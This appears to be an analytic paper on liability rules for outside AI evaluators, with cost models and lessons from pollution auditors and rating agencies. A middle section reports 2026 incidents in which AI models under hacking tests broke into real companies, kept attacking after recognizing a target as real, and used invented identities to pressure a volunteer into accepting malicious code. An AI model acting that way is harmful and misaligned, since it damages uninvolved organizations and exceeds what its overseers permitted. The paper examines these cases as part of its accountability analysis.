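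They recommend "targeted safe harbors" and reject blanket immunity. To qualify, an evaluator must test under published rules, disclose flaws responsibly, not take or misuse sensitive information, and not break other laws. It should then be protected from account suspensions as well as lawsuits. The evaluator would have to show that it met the conditions, and someone could check this after a dispute arose.

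Nearly all of these conditions concern how an evaluator behaves while testing. A safe harbor based on them would protect the auditor in their example, but it wouldn't clearly protect an auditor that the hospital sues for missing something. Brundage and colleagues seem to have considered such claims too, because they warn against a "liability gap" in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm within the scope of the audit.

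A safe harbor for evaluators can leave a victim short of full compensation even if the developer's liability stays the same. In the earlier example, the evaluator owed a quarter of the hospital's $20 million loss. If a safe harbor excused the evaluator and the developer paid only its own share, the hospital would be $5 million short, even though the developer was careless too. Legislators could close the gap by making the developer pay the excused share or by creating a fund to cover it.

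The gap would be widest if developers had their own protection. Brundage and colleagues are wary of giving them one, and think the case for it is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that best practice could not have prevented. The attack on the hospital was knowing misuse. If the developer and the evaluator could both show that they had followed best practice, the hospital would bear the whole $20 million. The hospital might well have lost an ordinary negligence case on those facts, but under the safe harbor the outcome would depend heavily on who defines best practice.

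To be sure of protection, an evaluator would need to be able to show a judge written rules on which systems it may attack, a record of the settings it checked before the test, complete logs, and dated messages to the developer about what it found. For protection against claims over a missed failure, it would also need to show that its methods were good enough, which is much harder while the field has no agreed standard.

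Brundage and colleagues suggest that the standard could come from a new body modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises financial auditors in the United States. It would set minimum standards, revoke the credentials of bad auditors and perhaps have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Its board would include many people from outside the AI and auditing industries. No such body exists for AI, so for now the developer first decides whether an evaluator followed the rules, and a court has the final say. HackerOne's terms for security research use common best practices to settle disagreements about good faith, which is sensible if such practices exist.

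### When the test itself does the harm

In 2026 several evaluators learned how unsettled those practices were when AI models broke into real organizations during tests of their hacking ability. Most of these break-ins happened in test environments built by Irregular, a company with offices in Israel and the United States that tests models for the leading developers. The developers had removed some of the usual safeguards so that Irregular could measure the models' capabilities. The models' task was to break into a fictional target, but their computers were also connected to the real internet.

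Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave the first account of these tests on July 30. One Claude model attacked a company whose web address happened to match the fictional target's name, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems. A third broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

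The other developers' reports followed over the next seven weeks. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told the company on July 29 that one of its models had broken into a real website. Meta confirmed on August 5 that its Muse Spark model had hacked another company. Google confirmed on September 18 that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, as Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Gemini took no information, according to Kerns (2026) in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*.

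Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, had connected the models it was testing to the internet on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 test runs in July, ten of which went beyond what AISI intended. In the worst one, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

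| Whose model | Who ran the environment | Why it could reach the internet | Who told the victims | What the developer or evaluator said about responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (four incidents) | Irregular | A misconfiguration, after a misunderstanding between the two companies | Anthropic | Anthropic approached the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone" |
| OpenAI | Irregular | A misconfiguration | OpenAI did not specify | OpenAI would review its approach to outside testing |
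| Meta | Irregular | A misconfiguration | Not clear from public statements | Meta attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular |
| Google (three incidents) | Irregular | Access that Irregular had not intended | Google | Google pointed to Irregular's changes to its testing |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | AISI | AISI allowed it deliberately | AISI, partly through the software platform GitHub | AISI accepted that its design choices partly enabled the behavior |

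Meta's spokesperson assigned blame most directly, citing "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta when it had notified the victim and who at the company is authorized to approve tests with reduced safeguards, and called for federal testing standards.

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular accepted part of the blame. It wrote that it had unintentionally made internet access available and that, through "human oversight," nobody had noticed that the fictional company's name belonged to a real domain. It said it had made sure the affected parties were notified. It traced the issue to a single test scenario, though Anthropic had described a different scenario for each of its first three incidents.

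It's still unclear who was supposed to disable internet access. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no access, but the machines Irregular supplied were connected. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which left them with different ideas of how the tests would run. Irregular probably broke its contract if the contract required a sealed environment. If the contract didn't specify this, Anthropic gave its model false information without checking.

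In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. By September, it had concluded that Claude had been reckless and had explained away strong evidence that its targets were real, although it still believed that a properly sealed environment would have prevented the incidents. Under the later explanation, more of the fault lies with the developer, because an evaluator can be expected to seal the test environment but didn't train the model.

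None of these statements is an acceptance of legal liability. Anthropic's sentence about responsibility describes how its engineers approached the repairs, in keeping with what the company calls a "blameless postmortem culture". Neither Irregular nor any developer appears to have announced compensation for a victim.

### Whether the testers were careless

A company damaged by Irregular's test would have a simpler negligence case than the hospital. It wouldn't need to prove that the evaluator had undertaken to protect it, because the general duty of care covers damage caused by the evaluator's own activities. Causation would also be easier to prove, because the test logs record what the model did step by step, while the hospital has to guess what the developer and the attacker would have done after a better report.

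Evaluators run thousands of simulations, so even a very rare accident can still pose a substantial risk. In its defense, Irregular could point out that, by its account, the accidents happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that it often had only 48 to 72 hours to finish an evaluation. At a rate of one in 10,000, an evaluator that ran 5,000 simulations would have about a 39% chance of at least one break-in (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰). Checking the connection before starting would have taken very little effort relative to that risk. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), security expert Matthew Mittelsteadt described cutting off the internet as a matter of "basic control measures".

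The developers would also have to explain their own conduct. Anthropic acknowledged that both companies could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly, and that watching the tests as they ran would have exposed the problem sooner. American courts generally don't let an injured person use later repairs to prove carelessness, but they may well allow a company's public explanation of what went wrong as evidence.

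AISI's case shows the danger of a safe harbor that depends on common practice. AISI wrote that open internet access and disabled filters "have been common practice in frontier AI evaluations". It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Under such a safe harbor, an evaluator that followed common practice in July 2026 could have claimed protection for a test that AISI no longer considers adequate. A court would do better to ask what was reasonable for the model under test.

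The older conditions for safe harbors also assume that a person is doing the testing. A person who accidentally gets into a stranger's database can stop and report it. The Claude models in these incidents worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run, and nobody was watching closely enough to stop them. The victims Anthropic first reached hadn't noticed the break-ins. Irregular didn't tell the developers about the Google incidents until late July, so those victims waited at least two months for a warning and had no reason in that time to change a stolen or guessed password. A useful condition for AI agents would require live monitoring and a way to stop the test automatically.

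### Why the developer can't waive a victim's claim

A developer's promise never to sue an evaluator binds only the developer. If the evaluator's test deletes a clinic's appointment records, the clinic can still sue, because it never agreed to that promise.

Permission is limited in the same way. When a developer calls research "authorized" under the hacking law, it permits access to its own computers but can't permit access to the clinic's. HackerOne's explanation of safe harbors likewise describes protection from legal action brought by the organization that makes the statement.

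Good faith would help the evaluator against some of the clinic's claims. A hacking claim normally requires intentional access, and the evaluator's staff thought the target was fictional. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and carried on, but no court appears to have decided whether a model's reasoning can count as its operator's intention. Negligence doesn't require intention, so good faith wouldn't defeat that claim. The clinic's main difficulty would be showing that deleted records are damaged property and not only a financial loss.

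A developer can offer to indemnify its evaluator against outsiders' claims, but the usual indemnity covers work the client authorized and might not fit these incidents. The developer authorized an attack on a fictional company, and the model attacked a real one with the same name. The developer could refuse to pay because it never approved that target, and the evaluator could reply that the developer's own model chose it. EDRM (2026), which advises legal and compliance professionals, recommends that companies buying a model ask how the developer's contracts allocate liability and indemnities for such tests.

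## How liability changes what an evaluator tests and reports

Evaluators decide how thoroughly to test an AI model before anyone knows whether it will do harm, and what they might have to pay afterwards affects that decision. A simple calculation for one evaluation shows how. Its figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured most of them.

### The evaluator's choice

The evaluator's expected profit is:

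profit = fee − cost of testing − (chance of a dangerous failure × chance of missing it × what the evaluator would pay)

Suppose an evaluator charges $500,000. Basic testing costs $100,000 and misses 40% of dangerous failures, while thorough testing costs $350,000 and misses 10%. One AI model in 20 has a dangerous failure, and each missed failure does $1 billion in harm. The chance of a missed failure is then 2% with basic testing (0.05 × 0.4) and 0.5% with thorough testing (0.05 × 0.1).

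The table compares five rules. Under strict liability, the evaluator pays for every failure it misses until its money runs out. Under negligence, thorough testing counts as due care, so the evaluator pays only for failures it misses when it does basic testing. "Cover" means liability insurance. The calculation assumes that the insurer can see how well the evaluator tests and charges exactly the average payout, which real insurers won't do.

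| Rule | Profit from basic testing | Profit from thorough testing | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immunity | $400,000 | $150,000 | Basic |
| Liability capped at the fee | $390,000 | $147,500 | Basic |
| Strict liability, $5 million in assets | $300,000 | $125,000 | Basic |
| Strict liability, $50 million in cover | –$600,000 | –$100,000 | Turn down the job |
| Negligence, $50 million in cover | –$600,000 | $150,000 | Thorough |

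Take the third rule. Basic testing leaves the evaluator $400,000 after costs, but it also has a 2% chance of losing its $5 million, which costs it $100,000 on average. (The cap in the second row would need a statute to bind the people harmed.)

Basic testing is most profitable under the first three rules. Under the fourth rule, the evaluator loses money whichever test it runs, so at this fee it leaves the market. Thorough testing is most profitable only under the fifth rule, and only if courts can tell how thoroughly the evaluator tested.

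### What the public gains from thorough testing

Thorough testing costs an extra $250,000 and lowers the chance of a $1 billion disaster by 1.5 percentage points, which is worth $15 million on average. Under immunity, the evaluator would bear the full cost and receive none of the benefit.

The gain is $15 million only if a report always prevents the harm. In the hospital example, an honest report had a 56% chance of preventing the attack. At that rate the gain falls to $8.4 million, still more than 30 times the extra cost of thorough testing. The size of the possible harm matters much more. If the worst possible result of a failure were the $20 million attack on one hospital, thorough testing would prevent only $300,000 of harm on average, barely more than the extra cost.

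The public is worst off if liability drives the evaluator away, because the expected harm is $50 million with no evaluation, $20 million with basic testing and $5 million with thorough testing. Strict liability with $50 million in cover could therefore leave people worse off than immunity, even though immunity encourages weak tests.

If the fee rose to $600,000, the evaluator would break even on thorough testing under the fourth rule. A developer that expected to be liable for the disaster would spend the extra $100,000 to avoid $15 million in expected losses, and it could write thorough testing into the contract. A developer with a legal shield would have much less reason to do either. For this reason, the shield that legislators removed from California's SB 813 might have weakened outside testing, even without changing what evaluators owed.

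### Evaluators with too little to lose

Economists call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it can't pay the full amount it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets and plans for a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may build a plant it shouldn't, and then spend too little on making it safe.

An evaluator with $5 million is in the same position. Thorough testing costs an extra $250,000 and reduces the chance of a miss by 1.5 percentage points, so under strict liability it is worth the money only if the evaluator has more than about $16.7 million at stake ($250,000 ÷ 0.015). But at a fee of $500,000, thorough testing stops being profitable when the evaluator has more than $30 million at stake.

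| Amount the evaluator could lose | Best choice under strict liability | Best choice under negligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than $12.5 million | Basic | Basic |
| $12.5 million to $16.7 million | Basic | Thorough |
| $16.7 million to $30 million | Thorough | Thorough |
| More than $30 million | Turn down the job | Thorough |

A negligence rule can induce proper care with less money at stake than strict liability needs, because a careful evaluator owes nothing under negligence, whereas under strict liability care only makes a payment less likely. Shavell proved in general that people take more care under strict liability as their assets grow, and that under negligence they switch to proper care at a lower level of assets, though those with very few assets still take too little care.

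Buying insurance would put more money at stake, but an evaluator with few assets has little reason to buy it. Under strict liability, $50 million in cover costs $250,000 on average if the evaluator tests thoroughly. Without insurance, the evaluator with $5 million can expect to lose only $25,000 from the same testing. Nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

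A government could make liability insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that this improves care if insurers can observe how careful the insured party is, but tends to weaken care if they can't. If the premium stays the same however well the evaluator tests, it gives the evaluator no reason to spend the extra $250,000. Compulsory insurance can also shut out people who can't afford the premium, even when their work does more good than harm. The fourth rule shuts out an evaluator whose thorough testing would prevent $45 million of expected harm.

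### What a court can see

The fifth rule depends on a jury being able to distinguish $100,000 of testing from $350,000. With $50 million in cover, thorough testing earns the evaluator more as long as injured people can prove carelessness in more than a quarter of the cases where it occurred. If they can prove it in only one case in five, basic testing earns $200,000 and thorough testing earns $150,000.

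An evaluator could help by keeping good records, but a careless evaluator would prefer not to keep them. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, found a similar problem in a model of professionals, such as doctors, who decide whether to check an AI system's advice. A rule that excuses those who check can require a lot of information that a court can verify.

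*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes several ways to make an evaluator's effort visible. The evaluator would record its questions, methods and evidence requirements before testing, then document and justify any changes. An oversight body would review a mix of randomly chosen evaluations, high-stakes ones and those that had drawn credible complaints. If the body found an unsupported conclusion, the evaluator would have to redo the analysis or testing at its own expense.

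They also suggest blind proficiency tests, an idea from forensic laboratories, in which evaluators don't know which of their routine cases are simulated. Such tests could greatly reduce the penalty needed to encourage careful work. Suppose an oversight body hid one known flaw in every AI model it sent for testing. Basic testing would miss the flaw 40% of the time and thorough testing 10%, so a fine of $850,000 per miss would cost a basic tester $255,000 more on average than a thorough one. That is just enough to justify thorough testing. An evaluator with $5 million could pay the fine, so frequent small penalties can work when a rare, enormous one fails. However, evaluators might get good at finding planted flaws while remaining bad at finding real ones.

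How a government pays evaluators also affects how well they check. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, modeled a market of private regulators that AI companies must hire. If the government pays every regulator the same amount, low-quality checking remains more profitable because it is cheaper. Paying a bounty for each unsafe company caught doesn't reward good regulators either, because companies can see how good their regulator is and behave safely under a good one, which then catches nobody and earns no bounty. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught.

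With the figures used here, the government would have to withhold about $16.7 million after a miss if misses were discovered only through disasters. Planting flaws for the evaluator to find would make withholding payment affordable.

License revocation, which the FRONTIER Act relies on, has the same difficulty. To replace liability, the license would have to be worth about $16.7 million to the evaluator, or the profit from 111 thorough evaluations at $150,000 each. Roughly five developers would need an IVO's assessment every six months, so the whole market would have only about ten assessments a year. The threat of revocation would be stronger if higher fees made a license more valuable, or if the Commerce Department found misses before anyone was hurt.

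### The cost of an unwelcome report

So far the evaluator has lost money only by missing failures, but finding them can also be expensive. Kalkar and colleagues warn that leniency wins repeat business when developers can shop around. Even evaluators that take no fee can feel this pressure. Brundage and colleagues note that access to future models depends on good relations with developers, which may lead assessors to soften their conclusions. (Experiments on auditors in other industries have tested how much such pressure changes their reports.)

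Suppose a warning costs the evaluator $2 million in future profit, whether or not the warning is correct. Thorough testing finds real failures in 4.5% of AI models, compared with 3% for basic testing. It may also raise more false alarms, for example by mistaking a harmless answer for dangerous help. Say it wrongly flags 4% of safe models, and basic testing flags 1%. The results under the fifth rule are:

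| | Basic testing | Thorough testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profit before lost work | –$600,000 | $150,000 |
| Work lost after correct warnings | –$60,000 | –$90,000 |
| Work lost after false alarms | –$19,000 | –$76,000 |
| Final profit | –$679,000 | –$16,000 |

The careful evaluator now loses money even though it owes no damages. A slightly higher fee would keep it in business, but the incentive would still be bad. Under strict liability, each dollar of work lost after a correct warning cancels the incentive created by a dollar of liability for a miss.

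If each false alarm also costs society $10 million by delaying a useful product, the extra false alarms from thorough testing cost about $285,000 per evaluation. That is small compared with the $15 million gain, but it would matter a great deal for a failure that could harm only one hospital.

An evaluator is most tempted to keep quiet after it has found a dangerous failure. Suppose it has $5 million to lose and thinks there is a 20% chance that the failure will cause harm that someone traces back to its report. If it keeps quiet, it can expect to lose $1 million in damages. If it reports the failure, it loses $2 million in business. Insurance may not change this choice, because insurers commonly refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing, but fear of prosecution or conscience might.

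A good reputation doesn't reliably prevent this either. In *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, Partnoy (2004) argued that a firm can rationally use up its reputation, like any other asset, when the profit exceeds the cost. An evaluator that expects to close or change its business next year has less reason to protect its name.

Immunity could encourage honest reports if it applied to warnings. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) discusses a proposal to protect gatekeepers, such as accountants, who report suspicions about a client to a designated regulator. They would be shielded from lawsuits over the information they provided, as long as they continued to act in good faith. The FRONTIER Act's immunity instead protects an evaluator that gives no warning because it found no problem. Even with immunity for warnings, an evaluator could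 still lose the client by giving one.

### Narrowing the scope instead of testing more

An evaluator facing a large liability can test more or promise less. Suppose that for $20,000 its lawyers can narrow the contract and add disclaimers that reduce what it would owe after a careless miss from $50 million to $5 million. Under negligence, the evaluator would then earn $280,000 from basic testing with the new wording, but only $150,000 if it spent another $250,000 on thorough testing.

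Most of that protection would come from the narrower scope, as it did for the laboratory in *Dekens*. An evaluator that worries about cyberattacks can agree to test only for deception. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope can let a company meet its commitments in form while leaving critical risks unexamined. The developer may be happy with this because it can still announce an outside evaluation.

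Readers need to know some of an evaluation's limits, such as how thorough the testing was. With the figures above, a clean result lowers the chance of a dangerous failure from 5% to about 2% if the testing was basic, and to about 0.5% if it was thorough. The evaluator might write "found no dangerous failure" in both reports, though the remaining risk is four times as high after basic testing.

A disclaimer is honest information if it helps readers tell these two reports apart. Compare these statements:

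- "We made 200 attempts over three weeks and did not test the model with internet access."
- "The model may have dangerous capabilities that this evaluation did not identify."

The developer can use the first statement to decide what to test next, and a hospital that plans to connect the model to the internet can take it as a warning. It is fair for such a statement to reduce the evaluator's liability, because it gives someone else the chance to deal with the remaining risk. The second statement is true of every evaluation. If it appears in both the $100,000 and the $350,000 report, it protects the evaluator without informing anyone.

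Even a specific disclaimer can make a report of little use if it excludes what readers most wanted to know. Suppose an evaluator reports "no serious cyber capability" but mentions in an appendix that it never let the model use hacking tools. It has told readers little about what real attackers could do with the model. The limit belongs in the conclusion, which should read "no serious cyber capability without tools". A good reason to insist on this wording is that a developer would find it harder to quote in a press release.

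Brundage and colleagues recommend that a report list each exclusion and the reason for it, such as a lack of time or a refusal of access. The reason can be as useful as the exclusion. If the developer refused access to its customer-specific versions, a buyer of one of those versions should ask why. If the evaluator left out cyberattacks because its lawyers were worried about liability, readers should know that too.

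Kalkar and colleagues propose treating "insufficient evidence" as a valid evaluation result. A report would separate what passed, what failed and what the evaluator couldn't assess. This would make it harder for a developer to get a clean report by withholding information. However, an evaluator afraid of lawsuits could say it couldn't assess any of the difficult questions, so someone would need to check whether a competent evaluator could have answered more of them.

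One partial solution is to hold evaluators strictly liable for false descriptions of their own work, but liable for missed failures only when they were careless. An evaluator that claims 200 attempts should have the logs to prove it, and checking those logs is much easier than deciding whether 200 was enough. This rule would make the descriptions more reliable, though it wouldn't by itself make evaluators test more.

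### Evaluators as gatekeepers

Legal scholars have debated for decades when accountants, banks and lawyers should be liable for their clients' wrongdoing. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate. For example, an accountant can refuse to sign an audit that a company needs before it can sell shares.

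Most AI evaluators can't block a release, because the developer doesn't need their approval. They influence it through what they tell the public, the government or the developer's own board. Liability would do more good under a law that required a favorable report before release, since an evaluator could then keep a dangerous model off the market by refusing to sign.

Gatekeeper liability also raises prices, and Hamdani (2003) warned in *Gatekeeper Liability* that this may drive away only law-abiding clients. Suppose half of developers are careful and have dangerous failures in 1% of their models, while the rest are careless and have them in 9%. Under strict liability with $50 million in cover, thorough testing costs an evaluator $400,000 for a careful developer and $800,000 for a careless one. An evaluator that can't tell them apart must charge everyone at least $600,000. If evaluation is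 voluntary, careful developers may refuse to pay $200,000 more than it costs to evaluate them. Once they leave, the price for careless developers rises to $800,000.

Hamdani also recognized that more liability gives gatekeepers a reason to monitor their clients. Mandatory evaluation would keep the careful developers from leaving, and under negligence a careful evaluator owes no damages, so it doesn't need to raise its price to cover them.

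If the evaluator can tell careless developers from careful ones, it may turn the careless ones away, as Brundage and colleagues fear. Yet replacing basic testing with thorough testing is worth $27 million to the public for a careless developer's model, but only $3 million for a careful developer's.

After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the law professor John Coffee proposed a compromise. As Partnoy describes it, gatekeepers would be strictly liable, but only up to a multiple of the highest annual revenue they had recently received from the client. In the example, a cap of ten times the fee would be $5 million, the same amount at stake as in the third row of the first table, so the evaluator would still choose basic testing. The multiple would have to be at least 34 to change its decision. For an unpaid evaluator such as METR, the cap would be zero.

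Partnoy objected that such a cap does not depend on the size of the harm, so a gatekeeper would take too much care over small frauds and too little over large ones. The cap also makes it harder to charge risky clients more, because a higher fee raises the amount the gatekeeper might owe.

Partnoy preferred to make gatekeepers liable for a percentage of whatever the client had to pay. *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* proposes that gatekeepers choose and disclose the percentage themselves, subject to a legal minimum. At 5%, one of the figures Partnoy used, the evaluator would owe $50 million for the $1 billion disaster and would turn down the job unless its fee rose. But publishing the percentage has a benefit that neither table captures. An evaluator that accepts 3% of the developer's liability for cyberattacks and only 0.1% for biological weapons gives readers a better idea than most disclaimers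 would of how confident it is in each part of its report.

Coffee and Partnoy both preferred strict liability to negligence for accountants, partly because it is expensive for courts to decide whether a gatekeeper was careful. This is a serious objection to negligence for AI evaluators, whose field has no settled standard of care. But strict liability requires a legislature to set the right amount of liability, and that amount depends on the client. With a fee of $500,000, an evaluator will test a careless developer's models thoroughly and still make a profit only if it has between about $9 million and $17 million at stake. For a careful developer, the range is $83 million to $150 million, so no single amount works for both. Negligence seems the better choice for now, provided that evaluators have enough insurance and keep records a court can use.

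### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that every missed failure leads to a successful claim. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, point out that liability also fails when injured people never get the defendant into court. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), a model of companies that sell and use AI, penalties apply only if the harm leaves usable evidence, and the seller's choices affect how much evidence exists. If only half of disasters left enough evidence to sue the evaluator, the evaluator would need about $33 million at stake for strict liability to make thorough testing worthwhile.

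Failure rates will change too. If developers improved their models so that only 1% had dangerous failures, the $16.7 million figure would rise to $83 million, because an evaluator that skipped the extra tests would rarely be caught. Thorough testing would still be worth $3 million to the public. De Chiara and colleagues found the same effect among people who use AI advice, who may stop checking a more accurate system even when they should keep checking it.

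A developer that expects thorough outside testing might do less of its own, which would reduce the $15 million gain. It might instead fix more problems in advance to avoid an embarrassing report, which would increase the gain.

Not all evaluators try to maximize profit. A nonprofit whose staff joined to prevent disasters may test as thoroughly as it can under any of the five rules. Liability can't improve its work much, but it can bankrupt the organization or lead its board to avoid evaluating the riskiest models.

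Finally, the evaluator in the example knows that spending another $250,000 will reduce its miss rate from 40% to 10%. Real evaluators don't know their miss rates, because nobody has a complete list of a frontier model's dangerous failures to check their findings against. An evaluator that is unsure which tests work but knows it might be sued could reasonably spend the money on whatever would look most careful to a jury.

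## Evidence from industries where companies pay their own inspectors

Nobody has measured how AI evaluators respond to the threat of a lawsuit, but researchers have studied pollution auditors, credit rating agencies and financial auditors, who usually work for the companies they judge. The best evidence is about what happens when someone else chooses and pays the inspector, while the evidence on liability is more mixed.

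### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered highly polluting factories to have an outside audit every year. Each plant hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times, measure air and water pollution, and send the results to the state regulator. An audit firm could keep a client for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for filing false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

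Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator over two years. Their sample was 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. They left 240 under the old rules and changed four things at the other 233:

- A lottery chose each plant's auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
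- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' own results.

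| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings of airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Auditors seem to have picked numbers in this range because a reading there would pass without looking suspicious. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the gap between 39% and 14% suggests that some auditors were still inventing numbers.

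Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting better auditors.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants strongly influenced the 0.21 estimate, and limiting the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

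The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. These plants were the most likely to face severe penalties. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases when the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest reports reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

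Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody checks the work, an auditor can take a higher fee and carry on as before, and if the plant still chooses its auditor, a reputation for leniency still brings in business.

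The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. Gujarat adopted part of it in 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes the software that now assigns auditors at random, so that neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence the choice. The state also fixed auditors' fees. But according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the regulator had not yet started on-site rechecks, and two other states that considered the reform had not changed their systems. The experiment doesn't show whether random assignment and fixed fees work without rechecks.

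### Assigning and paying AI evaluators centrally

A central pool for AI evaluation would cost developers little. If the US government charged the roughly five developers that would need an IVO under the FRONTIER Act, and used the money to buy each of them two $1 million evaluations a year, the pool would need about $10 million a year. Under the bill's definition, each developer spends an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI, so the charge would be less than 0.1% of their combined spending.

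The small number of evaluators and developers is a bigger problem. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. Most of the evaluation reports since April 2025 that METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists come from partnerships with two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. If a lottery chose among three evaluators every six months, a developer would get each one about once every 18 months. The developer couldn't dismiss a strict evaluator, which is the main benefit of a lottery, but it could still reward a lenient one with consulting work or hire its staff.

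A lottery would therefore need rules about other ties between developers and auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between the two, and standard terms of engagement that stop developers from shopping for a favorable auditor. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on their clients.

Frequent rotation would waste a lot of time, because each new evaluator has to learn how a developer works before judging it. METR's first embedded assessment at Anthropic took eleven weeks. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where the auditor has much to learn about the client, and assignments of two or three years might suit AI. The lottery should also be limited to evaluators with the right skills, since a team that specializes in AI deception may know little about biological weapons.

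The rechecks would be the hardest part to copy. The legal limit for particles from a boiler in Gujarat was 150 milligrams per cubic meter, and two competent laboratories could measure them in the same way. AI evaluators have no such limit and often no standard method. OpenAI points out that an AI agent's performance also depends on the test environment and on the "harness", the software that controls how the model uses tools, tracks information and recovers from mistakes. A second team with a better harness might find a hacking ability that a careful first team missed.

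A regulator could check whether an evaluator reported its tests honestly by having another team rerun a random fifth of them with the same model, prompts and harness. Large differences would suggest that the evaluator had invented or cherry-picked its results, but the check wouldn't show whether it had chosen good tests.

We can learn only a limited amount about AI from the Gujarat results. Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure pollution and often chose not to report it, whereas an AI evaluator may not know how to find a dangerous ability, even if it wants to report one. Central payment would remove a reason to hide findings, but it would improve the evaluator's methods only by paying for more time.

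### Rating agencies that refused to be liable

Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Since the 1970s, borrowers have usually paid for their own ratings, and there is some evidence that this affects the ratings. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

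In 2007 and 2008, many highly rated securities built from mortgages and other loans defaulted. Congress responded in July 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which made it easier for investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to take action against the credit rating agencies that rated such securities. Investors suing for fraud could now get past the first stage of a lawsuit by showing that an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate what it was rating. Previously, agencies had often defeated such lawsuits by arguing that ratings were opinions and therefore free speech.

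The Act also exposed agencies to "expert liability" for ratings in the documents that companies file when they sell securities to the public. This standard is much tougher than ordinary negligence because, when an expert's statement is materially false, the expert has to prove that it investigated properly and had good reason to believe the statement, rather than investors having to prove that it was careless.

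However, a company can't present someone as an expert in these documents without that person's consent, and the agencies refused to give it. Standard & Poor's, Moody's, Fitch and DBRS withdrew their ratings from public offering documents, which derailed a planned sale of securities backed by Ford car loans, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*. Ford couldn't leave the ratings out, because sellers had to disclose any ratings the sale depended on, according to the SEC's *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010).

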